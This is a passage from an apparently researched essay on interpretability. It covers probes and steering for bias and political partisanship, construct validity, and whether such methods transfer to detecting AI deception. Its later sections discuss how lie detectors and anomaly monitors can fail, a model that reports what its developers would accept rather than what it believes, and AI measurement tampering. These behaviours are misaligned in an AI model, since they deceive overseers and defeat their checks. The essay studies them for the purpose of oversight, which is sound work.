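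These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment also permits providers and users of AI systems in general to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This helps with outcome audits, since auditors can't compare groups of applicants without knowing who belongs to each. The data could also supply labels for training probes.

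Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that a hiring system already on the market before the new date may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless someone substantially alters it. But employers can't avoid the Act's duties merely by having a person sign off on each decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says that the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much the system influences the decision.

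European data protection law comes closer to requiring information about a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues point to a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing, and suggest that interpretability could help companies provide such explanations. This might be useful because, in the hiring study, the models' own explanations never mentioned the applicant's race or gender.

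### Bias in contexts that nobody tested

Internals have more to offer when an outcome audit misses the situation in which the bias appears. Zollo and colleagues built four cases in which a system could pass a fairness test and still discriminate:

- A model performs equally well for every group by a standard measure, but its use leads an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates.
- The result of an adversarial test depends on how the testers run it, so an unfair model can pass.
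- A model looks fair in single exchanges but not in longer conversations.
- A user changes a setting after the test, such as how randomly the model picks its words, and this changes how fairly it behaves.

The hiring study adds a fifth case, since its gaps grew once the prompt described the company.

Better outcome tests can solve part of the problem. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured 10.5% instability across three wordings of a question, compared with 6.3% across repeated identical calls. In 9 of 28 model pairs, the comparison reversed from one task to another. But spreading a fixed budget over a wide range of prompts kept the average error under 2 percentage points, compared with 10.6 when the budget was concentrated on a few. An auditor with limited money should therefore try more varied prompts before trying to read activations.

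This becomes expensive when the bias is rare. Suppose that one realistic prompt in 200 makes a model discriminate. The chance that n random prompts include at least one of these is

1 − (199/200)ⁿ.

If about one prompt in 200 makes a model treat applicants unequally, an auditor who tries 20 prompts has about a 10% chance of including one, and needs about 600 for a 95% chance. The auditor also has to test enough pairs of applicants on each prompt to reveal a gap. Sharkey and colleagues expect auditors who can probe a network directly to be much better at finding such rare errors, but they don't offer an experiment that shows this.

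The hiring study offers some support, because its edit worked under prompts that weren't used to build it. An employer could apply such an edit without first finding every prompt that causes bias. Karvonen and Marks had much less success predicting bias before it appeared.

Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, went further and tried to measure bias without any outcome test. Their method, BiasLens, steers a model towards a concept such as "doctor" and records which SAE features change. It does the same for "male" and "female", then computes

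bias = |cos(doctor, male) − cos(doctor, female)|,

where the cosine is 1 if two concepts change the features in the same direction and 0 if the changes are unrelated. If "doctor" scores 0.5 with "male" and 0.3 with "female", the bias is 0.2. The team reports that BiasLens found a bias related to patients' insurance status in simulated clinical cases, which existing tests would have had difficulty detecting.

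They also report correlations above 0.85 with established measures of bias, but their full results are much less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 1.00 with one outcome measure and −0.94 with another. These values are also consistent with ranking only six items, in which case a few swaps could change them a lot. A score like this can suggest where to look for bias, but someone still has to check whether the model's decisions differ.

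### Political neutrality as another kind of fairness

People who ask for fair AI want different things. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma that models should not favour, but many fairness researchers see the same ideas as a remedy for discrimination.

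Researchers were already looking for ideology inside models before the order gave companies a reason to do so. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) treat political leaning as a fairness problem. They wrote pairs of opposing responses to statements from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social scale. They trained classifiers to separate the two sides at five layers of a model, then combined the results into one steering direction, giving more weight to layers where the classifiers worked well. They tested models from DeepSeek and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters.

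The combined direction reduced measured social bias by about 50% and economic bias by less than 5%. Directions from single layers did better on economic bias, with a reduction of up to 30%. But the team measured bias by counting keywords:

bias = (keywords from one side − keywords from the other) / all keywords found.

An answer that uses "equality" and "rights" once each and "heritage" once scores (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33 towards the progressive side. An answer that attacks equality still scores as progressive if it uses the word. An answer with none of the listed words scores zero, as if it were neutral. The steering may therefore have changed the models' vocabulary more than their positions.

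A government buyer may not need this kind of evidence, because much of the checking, as with hiring, can be done from outside. The order lets vendors disclose ideological judgements through documents such as system prompts and evaluations, and tells officials to avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable.

The same tool can serve people with opposite aims. Supporters of the order would presumably want to remove a model's preference for Black applicants, and the affine edit can do that. Someone who thinks employers should make up for past exclusion might want to keep that preference. Finding the race direction lets either of them change the model's behaviour, but they still have to decide which behaviour is fair.

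Many fairness researchers doubt that technical corrections should be the priority. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complains in his essay *algorithmic fairness category error* that the field has concentrated on differences between groups and turned this into a ritual of "bias audits". Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as favouring remedies such as participatory design, institutional governance and regulation. The statement on DAIR's website called for companies to document their training data and model architectures, and for the people most affected by AI to have a say. Someone can therefore believe fairness is reason enough for research and still think probes and edits are a poor way to pursue it.

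### Who pays for interpretability and directs it

Sharkey and colleagues say that private-sector research teams strongly influence interpretability. They credit these companies with much of the field's progress, but warn that they publish more selectively than universities, often have financial conflicts of interest, and may be less transparent. In one example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a British parliamentary committee in 2023 that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false and say the firm was using modest progress to lobby against regulation.

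The review reflects this mixture of interests. Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems deceiving people, compiled it with funding from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Contributors came from universities, non-profits, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. The review does not break down the field's funding, so readers can't tell from it how much comes from industry or how much goes to fairness.

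Companies influence fairness research too. Gebru criticised Amazon for funding fairness research jointly with the US National Science Foundation while selling facial analysis tools to the police and trying to discredit two Black women who had found bias in those tools.

Companies also control access to their models' activations, which is why Karvonen and Marks could test their edit only on open models. If a company keeps its model's activations private, outside researchers can show that the model discriminates, but only the company can examine them to find out why.

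## Whether these constructs can be located reliably

Giving outsiders access to a model's activations would help only if their detectors measured what they were meant to measure. If a race detector actually tracks the prestige of an applicant's college, an auditor will draw the wrong conclusion about discrimination, and a manipulation detector that tracks tone would similarly mislead an overseer.

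Psychologists say a measurement has construct validity when it captures the concept it is named after. An arithmetic exam made up of long word problems has poor construct validity if pupils fail it because they read slowly. The exam might still predict who will struggle in mathematics, since slow readers often do, so accurate predictions don't show what it measures.

### Why an accurate probe can measure the wrong thing

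Suppose a probe is meant to score restaurant reviews by the writer's opinion of the service. One version gives 1 for good service and 0 for bad. A second version also adds 0.5 if the writer liked the food, so reviews that praise the service score 1 or 1.5, and reviews that criticise it score 0 or 0.5. Both versions separate the two groups perfectly, but the second version's score also depends on the writer's opinion of the food.

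Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses the algebra behind this example to explain a problem found in real probes. One test used biographies of surgeons and nurses, in which 90% of the surgeons in the training data were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Klein built 70 ordinary probes for occupation on Qwen2.5-7B, and 65 of them were statistically as accurate as the best one, which was almost perfect. A language model then rewrote the biographies, changing only first names, pronouns and gendered nouns. This moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the average surgeon's score and the average nurse's, depending on the probe.

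The restaurant reviews gave worse results. Among the service probes that matched the best one's accuracy, rewriting only the comments about food moved the score 54–83% of the way from one class to the other. Accuracy did not predict which probes had this fault, since the more accurate probes in Klein's tests were sometimes more sensitive to the wrong attribute and sometimes less.

A claim to have located a social construct should therefore pass four checks:

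- The detector predicts the construct in texts unlike those used to build it.
- Changing the activations it identifies changes the model's behaviour as expected.
- It responds to the construct and not to things that often accompany it, and editing it leaves other behaviour alone.
- A second measure of the same construct, built independently, gives similar answers.

The check on behaviour is hard to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The temporary silencing had disturbed other circuits that the song depends on. They recommend that researchers state beforehand what a component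 is supposed to compute, and predict which behaviours an edit should and shouldn't change.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

*The Amplifying Mirror*, a June 2026 paper by the political scientist Wendy Tam, is a good test case for these checks because it reports both a very accurate probe and a steering experiment. Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labelled with the member's party. She ran them through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones.

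The probes did little better than guessing in the earliest layers and became reliable around layer 14. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.945, meaning it scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, its answer was right 64.4% of the time.

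The two figures are not directly comparable. Many tweets give no hint of party, such as Senator Rand Paul's annual "Happy Festivus", and these lower accuracy much more than AUC. If 30% of each party's tweets gave no hint and received middling scores, and the probe sorted the rest perfectly, it would label 85% of all tweets correctly, guessing right on half of the unclear ones. Its AUC would be 0.955, because it could misorder a pair only when both tweets were unclear, which would happen 9% of the time. The fair comparison is therefore probably closer to 85% against 64%.

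That is still a large difference. Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. This may be true, but the probe had the advantage of learning from about 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples.

Tam also tried a simpler method, subtracting one party's average activations from the other's. The resulting direction had an AUC of only 0.715. She takes the gap as a sign that the model represents party in several dimensions, but noise could also explain it. Suppose the values follow bell curves, and the parties' averages differ by 1 on an axis where tweets typically vary by 0.5, and by 2 on an axis where they vary by 10. A difference of averages gives the noisy axis twice as much weight and reaches an AUC of about 0.57. A trained probe nearly ignores the noisy axis and reaches about 0.92. In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks divided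 by the standard deviation to limit this problem.

The partisan probe passes an easy version of the prediction check. Tam repeatedly trained it on part of the collection and tested it on the rest, so it did not succeed by memorising particular tweets. A harder version would train on some members of Congress and test on others, or train on tweets from Donald Trump's first presidency and test on tweets from Joe Biden's. One feature Tam found inside the direction suggests that the second test matters. Its 30 strongest examples were all Republican tweets attacking the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. Under a Republican president, tweets attacking the administration would mostly come from Democrats.

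### What changed when Tam steered the model

Tam then pushed the activations at layer 18 along the partisan direction, by 15–30% of their size, while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. She chose that layer because the direction was already stable there and enough layers remained for the push to affect the text.

Many of the completions changed as expected. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing fairer and more effective health care for every American, and when it was pushed right, its completion called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the leftward version cited an Economic Policy Institute study showing gains for low-paid workers, and the rightward version cited a Cato Institute study showing costs to families.

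Other completions did not fit this pattern. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way it was steered, and only its sources changed, from a Democratic senator to medical associations. On expanding the Supreme Court, the leftward version opposed it and attributed the phrase "grave threat" to Barack Obama. The rightward version referred to a power grab by Trump and included the point that the number of justices had changed before. Tam sorts the 150 results into changed positions, changed style and invented sources, with examples of each, but she does not count how many prompts fall into each group. Her claim that steering reliably reverses the model's stance is therefore hard to judge.

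The most striking result is the apparently invented quotations. The gentlest push to the right produced one from the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, predicting a tax increase of 20–30%. The people quoted are real and usually belong to the matching political side, but Tam could not trace the quotations to anything they had said. She infers that the direction encodes which people make which claims for each side. It could also encode a style of political communication in which a named politician, with party and state in brackets, attacks the other side's policy. If so, pushing along the direction would produce quotations whether or not the model's position moved, as it did on the Supreme Court.

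The direction also affected questions that are not openly political. For a prompt about where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. According to Tam, steering had no effect on advice about cars or home energy. She takes this to mean that the direction matters only for culturally loaded subjects, which is a reasonable reading of five examples. Steering by the same amount in a random direction would help show how much of the change is specific to party.

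Ablation was less successful. With the partisan direction removed, the model described Bernie Sanders in neutral biographical terms, but it still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and still warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam offers three explanations, all of which could be true: the model's partisan lean may be spread through its weights, party may be encoded in more directions than the one she removed, or later layers may rebuild the signal from what is left.

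Someone also has to judge which way a completion leans, and this is not always obvious. Tam says the ablated completion on the Supreme Court keeps a left-leaning framing, but the version she prints calls expanding the Court "a disaster for American democracy", a view more common among Republicans. The steering results would have been more convincing if several raters had judged the texts without knowing which edit had produced each one.

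### The author's politics and the model's

The labels in this study record the party of each tweet's author. The probe therefore learned to tell Republican authors from Democratic ones, which a model with no political leaning could also do. Tam acknowledges that the probe's direction is "whatever separates" the two parties' tweets, and that this may differ from other ideas of partisanship. She argues that steering along it would not have had such fitting effects if it were an accident of the data.

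That argument supports the claim that the model can use what the direction encodes, but it doesn't show that the model holds either party's views or normally places its users on this scale. Tam says that models adjust their answers to a user's inferred politics, but in her experiments the researcher moved the activations by hand. To test the claim, someone could give the model simulated users who reveal their politics, check whether the activations move along the direction, and then hold the activations fixed along it to see whether the answers stop changing.

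Party is also narrower than ideology, since a party label hides views such as a Democrat's opposition to abortion or a Republican's support for higher tariffs. The tweets are short public messages by politicians, who have strong reasons to repeat their party's talking points. Five of the ten most important features inside the direction were recognisable themes of this kind, including one about voting rights whose 30 strongest examples were all Democratic. A detector built from such themes might work well on campaign material but badly on a policy memo that never mentions them.

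### Three other searches for politics

Other researchers used different labels, which makes their results useful for comparison. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) began with seven models' own answers to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, given in 14 languages with 11 wordings of the instructions. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, and the lean was usually strongest in English. These answers measure the models' disposition, although the models had to choose one of four options and might respond differently in open conversation.

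For steering, the team used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They trained a probe on every attention head in Llama 3.1 8B, and the best probe was 90% accurate. They added the difference between the two groups' averages to the outputs of the 256 heads that best separated the groups, a quarter of the total. This moved the model's questionnaire answers left or right as intended in English, and directions built from English texts also moved its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Because the questionnaire is unlike the training texts, these results are better evidence than more steering on similar texts would be.

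The edit also damaged some answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues pushed the model towards liberal answers in Turkish, the average number of unusable responses rose from 0.6 to 32.8, out of 62 statements. In English the average stayed below two. A score based on the remaining Turkish answers is weak evidence of the model's politics in that language.

A single left–right scale may be too crude. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used four scales: equality versus markets, internationalism versus nationalism, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They asked GPT-4o to write statements from both ends of each scale about 970 news headlines, then trained probes on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 92–96%.

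One study found that an early layer of Llama 3 8B mixed up concepts that people usually place on opposite sides. The directions for economic equality and state authority had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8, which fell to −0.17 by layer 28. A researcher who built a single left-right detector from the early layer could therefore confuse support for redistribution with support for strong policing. On statements from outside the training set, separate probes for each concept kept their accuracy better than a single left-right probe did.

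The labels in this study record the viewpoint that GPT-4o was told to express, so the probes may partly detect how GPT-4o writes when it plays a socialist or a nationalist. The outside statements are not a fully independent measure, so they only partly rule this out. Some came from the Eight Values questionnaire, which also supplied the definitions of the four scales. The study shows the effect of steering on written answers mainly through examples.

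Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, looked for more abstract constructs, the "strict father" and "nurturing parent" frames described by the linguist George Lakoff. Lakoff argued that people think of the nation as a family, and that their political conclusions differ according to which kind of parent they favour. Asghari and Nenno had models write stories that evoke each frame, and human annotators checked many of them. They then trained probes on about 39 stories per group and found that a single one of the 4,096 numbers at layer 17 of Llama 3 8B was enough to pick out either frame fairly well. On stories held back from training, the F1 score, which combines the share of a frame's stories that the probe catches with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.81 for the strict father and 0.88 for the nurturing parent.

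Asghari and Nenno held back a fifth of the stories, only about 16 per test, so one more mistake would noticeably lower the score. They admit that the probe may rely on particular words. They removed "strict" and "nurturing" from the stories, but every strict-father story still contained "father", and "discipline" appeared 22 times. The comparison stories evoked different ideas, such as information spreading like a virus, so the probe might have detected only whether a story was about a family. A better comparison would use family stories that evoke neither frame, and political speeches that evoke one without mentioning a family.

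| Study | What the labels recorded | Main result | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Amplifying Mirror* | Party of the tweet's author | AUC of 0.945, and steering that changes framing and invents quotations | Other models |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Whether an English text was liberal or conservative | Steering moves questionnaire answers in five languages | Steering in other models, open-ended answers |
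| Hu, Yang and colleagues | Viewpoint GPT-4o was told to express | 92–96% accuracy, with some opposed concepts mixed up in early layers | How often steering changes full answers |
| Asghari and Nenno | Frame a story evoked | F1 of 0.81 and 0.88 from a single number | Turning a frame up or down |

Tam studied the same model as Gurgurov's team, so running Tam's probe on the liberal and conservative texts and the team's probes on the tweets could show whether they found the same thing. If both kept most of their accuracy, that would be strong evidence for a general representation of American politics. No one seems to have published this comparison.

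### How much a direction depends on its wording

Such comparisons may well disappoint. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers build these directions by taking the difference between the averages for prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped every pair around the same tasks.

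Two directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Two built from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A researcher who used one pair and kept adding tasks would get very stable results and might believe the direction was settled.

The choice of wording also changed the conclusions. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models recognise tests more often. On four Qwen models of different sizes, Noël found that 21 of the 36 pairs made recognition appear to rise with size and 15 made it appear to fall. Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the models. Adding tasks would barely have improved the comparison, but averaging over more wordings would have helped a lot.

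Noël did not test political directions, and the problem may be smaller for a concept with hundreds of thousands of natural examples. But researchers who study ideology also choose which texts represent left and right. If they use one set of tweets to compare the partisanship of several models, the differences they find could reflect how the models process tweets rather than how partisan they are.

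SAE features have a similar problem because they can change from one training run to the next. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that the groups of directions these features span are more reproducible than the individual features. If that holds for social constructs, researchers should make claims about a group of political directions and be more careful about naming a single feature.

### Edits that change the wrong behaviour

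Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) is the best-known test of whether edits affect only their target. It examined 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The team turned each feature up and down and measured the effect on a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, on questions about abortion and immigration, and on general knowledge.

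Within a moderate range of settings, steering did little damage to the model's general knowledge. But turning up a feature for gender-bias awareness from the bottom of this range to the top raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. The feature's name comes from the texts that activate it, which may have nothing to do with age.

The political features had similar side effects. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Turning up the immigration feature changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. In American politics, opposition to abortion often goes with opposition to immigration, so the first feature may represent a broader conservative outlook. If so, the team found a real feature but labeled it too narrowly. The team sampled only ten answers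 per question, so the smaller figure could also be mostly noise.

Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a feature is active do not reliably predict what the feature does. The team also found that ordinary prompts changed the model's answers on abortion and immigration about as well as adjusting features did, with comparable side effects. Results were better for two features, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives. Turning up either lowered bias across all nine categories, and the second did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. These features may be useful to a developer who wants less bias of every kind, but are less useful to a researcher who wants to know where the model represents age or disability.

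Claude 3 Sonnet is now several generations old, but later studies of open models found related problems. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, compared steering against stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in the untuned models, but in the tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the overall scores did not show. The paper suggests that fine-tuning packs activations into fewer directions, so that one edit affects several behaviours. This is a problem for both oversight and fairness, since nearly every model that people use has been fine-tuned in this way.

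Fine-tuning may also make these constructs harder to tell apart. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) found that after training on human ratings, the model seemed to associate different kinds of social bias more closely. It suggests that the model groups them together as subjects it should refuse to discuss. A researcher who thinks they have found a direction for racism in such a model might instead have found one for topics the model declines to discuss.

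Some evidence is more encouraging. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) reports that steering reduced social bias more than prompting or fine-tuning did, with little effect on overall performance, and that directions built from one data set worked on other tasks. It used directions learned from labelled examples, a method Anthropic did not test, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Lowering bias scores is also easier than changing only the targeted bias, because a direction that makes a model generally more cautious could lower every score. *SteeringSafety* (2025) addresses this by measuring an edit's intended effect and its side effects on other safety-related behaviour. Its design is descriptive, so it can show that an edit has side effects but not why.

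### Bias that survives removal

If a researcher has found all of a construct, removing it should leave nothing for another method to find. The method Bolukbasi and colleagues used to remove bias from word embeddings failed this test. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the bias had disappeared only under the definition used to remove it.

For example, suppose three words have these values, with gender as the first number: nurse (0.6, 0.9, 0.1), receptionist (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) and captain (−0.6, 0.1, 0.9). Setting the first number to zero makes all three neutral on the gender direction. But nurse and receptionist are still close together and far from captain because their other two numbers are similar. Anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically women can guess the stereotype for nurses from how close the two words are.

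Something similar happens in language models. Klein removed gender directions from the activations before training a probe to tell surgeons from nurses. Changing the gender of the person in a biography still moved the occupation score by 7% of the gap between the two jobs, down from 22% for an equally accurate probe trained without this step.

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction. Hu, Jiang and colleagues point to evidence that when researchers disable part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate. A model might therefore behave normally after an edit even though it had been using the removed part. This makes an unchanged decision weak evidence that the model ignores race. For the same reason, if a lean remains after ablation, the researcher has only weak evidence of having found the wrong direction.

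Researchers can guard against false success by testing an edit with a measure that wasn't used to build it. The hiring edit, built from short decision scenarios, did well on such a test by closing gaps between résumés. A fix that works on only one measure may move the bias elsewhere. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found this when it used prompts to give three models different personalities. The prompts changed the tone of the models' writing but did not consistently reduce differences in how favourably they wrote about different groups. The study did not edit activations, so it leaves open whether such edits would do better.

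### Building detectors that measure less of everything else

Much of the problem comes from the training data, which researchers can change. When Klein trained probes on data with equal numbers of male and female surgeons and nurses, changing a person's gender no longer moved the occupation score much in either direction. When the negative reviews in the training data used "I" and "my" more often than the positive ones, probes learned to treat the first person as a sign of a bad product, even though the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews. A probe can apparently pick up any pattern in its training data.

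Klein found that when balanced data isn't available, researchers can still choose better among the probes they already have. Klein kept the probe that did best on female surgeons and male nurses, the cases where gender points to the wrong job, rather than the most accurate probe, which is the usual choice. The candidates included probes trained after removing gender directions. In the Qwen experiment, this cut the effect of changing gender from 22% of the gap to 3%, and accuracy barely fell. The method needs gender labels but no rewritten biographies.

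A researcher could treat the congressional tweets the same way. Republicans and Democrats often tweet about the same bill in the same week, and a probe trained on matched pairs of such tweets could not rely on the subject or the date. Its AUC would probably be well below the original probe's 0.945, but the lower score would be better evidence of a partisan representation.

These remedies have limits. Klein tested only linear probes on two fairly small models. Klein also used two language models to check whether the rewritten texts had changed only what they should, and their ratings often differed. The method protects only against the confusions that a researcher thinks to name. For race in hiring, these might include college prestige, neighbourhood and social class, which most people would agree a race detector should ignore.

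Ideology is harder to agree on. Religious language often accompanies conservative views in the United States, and a researcher could treat it as a distraction to remove or as part of conservatism. The two choices would produce different detectors from the same texts. More data would not show which is correct, because researchers who choose differently disagree about what "conservatism" means.

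## Whether methods that work on bias also work on deception

A race detector could pass all four checks and still be weak evidence that the same method would detect deception. People who value bias research as practice for oversight need some of its results to carry over to deception, but the two problems differ in ways that could prevent this.

### Differences between bias and deception

When a model reads a biography, the subject's gender is a property of the input that the model only has to detect, whereas deceptive intent would be a property of the model itself. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detector as a method that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question. The same sentence can be a lie when one model writes it and an honest mistake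 when another does, so a detector can't label it from the words alone.

Researchers building a bias detector can collect a thousand biographies of women from the web. For a deception detector, they usually have to generate the examples by telling a model to lie or giving it a role that calls for lying, and a probe trained on those examples may learn to detect the instruction or the role instead of the deception.

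Researchers also lack a good equivalent of the name swap for deception, because nobody can swap one intention for another inside a model and leave everything else unchanged. A game could be a partial substitute. The model would belong to the red or the blue team and tell another player which one, and researchers would collect equal numbers of all four combinations of actual and claimed team.

| Actual team | Claimed team | Statement |
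|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | True |
| Red | Blue | Lie |
| Blue | Blue | True |
| Blue | Red | Lie |

Neither the team alone nor the claim alone predicts a lie here. If red is 1 and blue is −1, a linear probe that uses only these two facts has the score a × team + b × claim. The lies score a − b and b − a, and the true statements score a + b and −a − b. Each pair is centred on zero, so no threshold separates lies from true statements. A probe that succeeds must be using something else, such as whether the claim matches the team. Even that would not show intent, because a model ordered to name the wrong team would produce the same mismatch.

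Another difference is that a deceptive model would have a reason to keep its overseers ignorant, while a biased model isn't trying to hide its bias. The hiring models never mentioned race in their explanations, but nothing suggests they were trying to hide anything. Information that a model leaves out is probably easier to find than information it tries to conceal.

Researchers also get many chances to observe bias. Suppose a detector's scores for Black and White candidates differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to classify a single résumé. Over 24,000 pairs, the uncertainty in the average difference is about √(2/24,000), or 0.009 standard deviations, so the gap would be unmistakable.

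Deception may be rare, and an overseer may have to catch a single act. Suppose one turn in 10,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches half of the deceptive turns but also flags 1% of honest ones. In a million turns, it would catch 50 of the 100 deceptive turns and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. A detector with these error rates would be nearly useless for monitoring, though it would be fine for measuring a hiring gap.

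Deception may also vary in form. Boxo and colleagues counted dozens of directions for it in some models, and a method that finds one could miss the rest.

None of this means that methods for bias can't work on deception, though lessons from their failures may carry over better than their successes. Klein's occupation probes responded to gender because gender was correlated with occupation in the training data. A lie detector could likewise respond to role-play if role-play was correlated with lying in its training data, and researchers who have made the earlier mistake will know to check for this.

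### Truth and what smart people believe

Marks expected SHIFT to fail on his harder pair of classifiers, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether smart people believe it. He assumed the truth classifier would rely on the best guess of a model smarter than the smartest humans.

He thought training the SAEs and picking out the most influential features would go mostly fine, although he worried that SAEs miss some of what a model computes. He expected the last step, working out what the features represent, to fail completely.

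Reading features works for gender because anyone can see the word "she". Now suppose the classifiers rely on two features, one for truth and one for what smart people believe:

| Statement | Feature for truth | Feature for human belief |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Active | Active |
| Seven is an even number | Inactive | Inactive |
| A false claim that experts accept | Inactive | Active |
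| A true claim that experts reject | Active | Inactive |

Only the last two rows distinguish the features, and nobody knows which statements belong in them. More data doesn't help much, because a researcher who sees a feature become active on a disputed claim can't tell whether the claim is true or merely convincing. With biographies, by contrast, anyone can see when a person is both a man and a nurse.

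Popular misconceptions can help researchers rule out some candidates for a truth feature. If a feature is active on a myth that experts have debunked, it probably tracks what the public believes. But this doesn't make expert opinion any easier to separate from truth, and Marks thinks the method may only have exchanged one problem for an equally difficult one.

A commenter on Marks's proposal suggested that it would be a warning sign if a classifier used a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide what to answer, and not just how to phrase it. Marks himself hoped researchers could learn to identify a feature from the features that feed into it and what later parts of the network do with it. For example, a feature for human belief might depend on others that represent what people have been taught. His team had catalogued thousands of small circuits that could support such work, but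 he called the effort "pretty slapdash".

The wider problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report honestly what it believes about things its questioners can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. This result supports part of Marks's case.

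The running example is a model that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Suppose developers train two such models. One reports its best estimate of the weather, and the other reports whatever the developers would judge to be correct. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Then the wind gauge jams at zero, which both models can detect but the developers can't. The first infers from the other measurements that it is probably windy. The second answers "no wind" because the developers would accept that.

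The theorem is a reason to look beyond behaviour, but it doesn't show that looking inside a model would be enough. It rules out only certainty, so good training could still be likely to produce an honest model.

### Measurement tampering as a middle case

Marks looked for a problem easier than telling truth from belief but more relevant to catastrophic risk than gender bias. He settled on measurement tampering, in which an AI system alters the measurements people use to judge its work, so that the result looks good when it isn't. The thief who leaves a convincing picture on the vault camera is an example.

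Marks thought interpretability should do well here because the bad classifier has to represent something suspicious. In the vault example, its answer always depends on the camera, whereas he supposed that the good classifier didn't need to represent cameras at all. He added that if interpretability tools couldn't solve this problem, he would worry about their usefulness elsewhere.

His supposition may be wrong. A classifier that learns about the vault from camera footage may also need to represent the camera, if only to estimate how reliable it is. An overseer would then have to work out how each classifier uses information about the camera, which is harder than checking whether that information is present.

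Redwood Research had already built a test with four text datasets, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). The tester gets a trusted set, in which the measurements are known to be right, and an untrusted set with no labels, and must then decide which of the good-looking results in the untrusted set are real. The team's best guess was that detecting measurement tampering is the most important and tractable kind of latent-knowledge problem.

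Other reviewers were less convinced. One argued that nobody can build measurements robust enough for most of the important tasks people will want AI to do. Another was disappointed that so few researchers had adopted the benchmark.

Mechanistic anomaly detection also uses a trusted set to look for outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares a new input with trusted ones using influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same parameters. If the new input depends on parameters that no trusted example uses, the method treats the output as suspect.

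*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests detectors on models that behave normally with the name Alice and abnormally with the name Bob. The detectors learn the typical activations on trusted Alice examples, then score other examples by how much their activations differ. One of the two versions tested also uses unlabelled test data.

This approach has an advantage for deception, because nobody has to define deception or collect examples of it. However, it detects unusual behavior rather than dishonesty, so a truthful answer on an unfamiliar subject could trigger an alarm, and a habit of deceiving that was already present in the trusted examples would look normal. The quirky models are also closer to the gender case than they may seem, because a name in the input determines how they behave.

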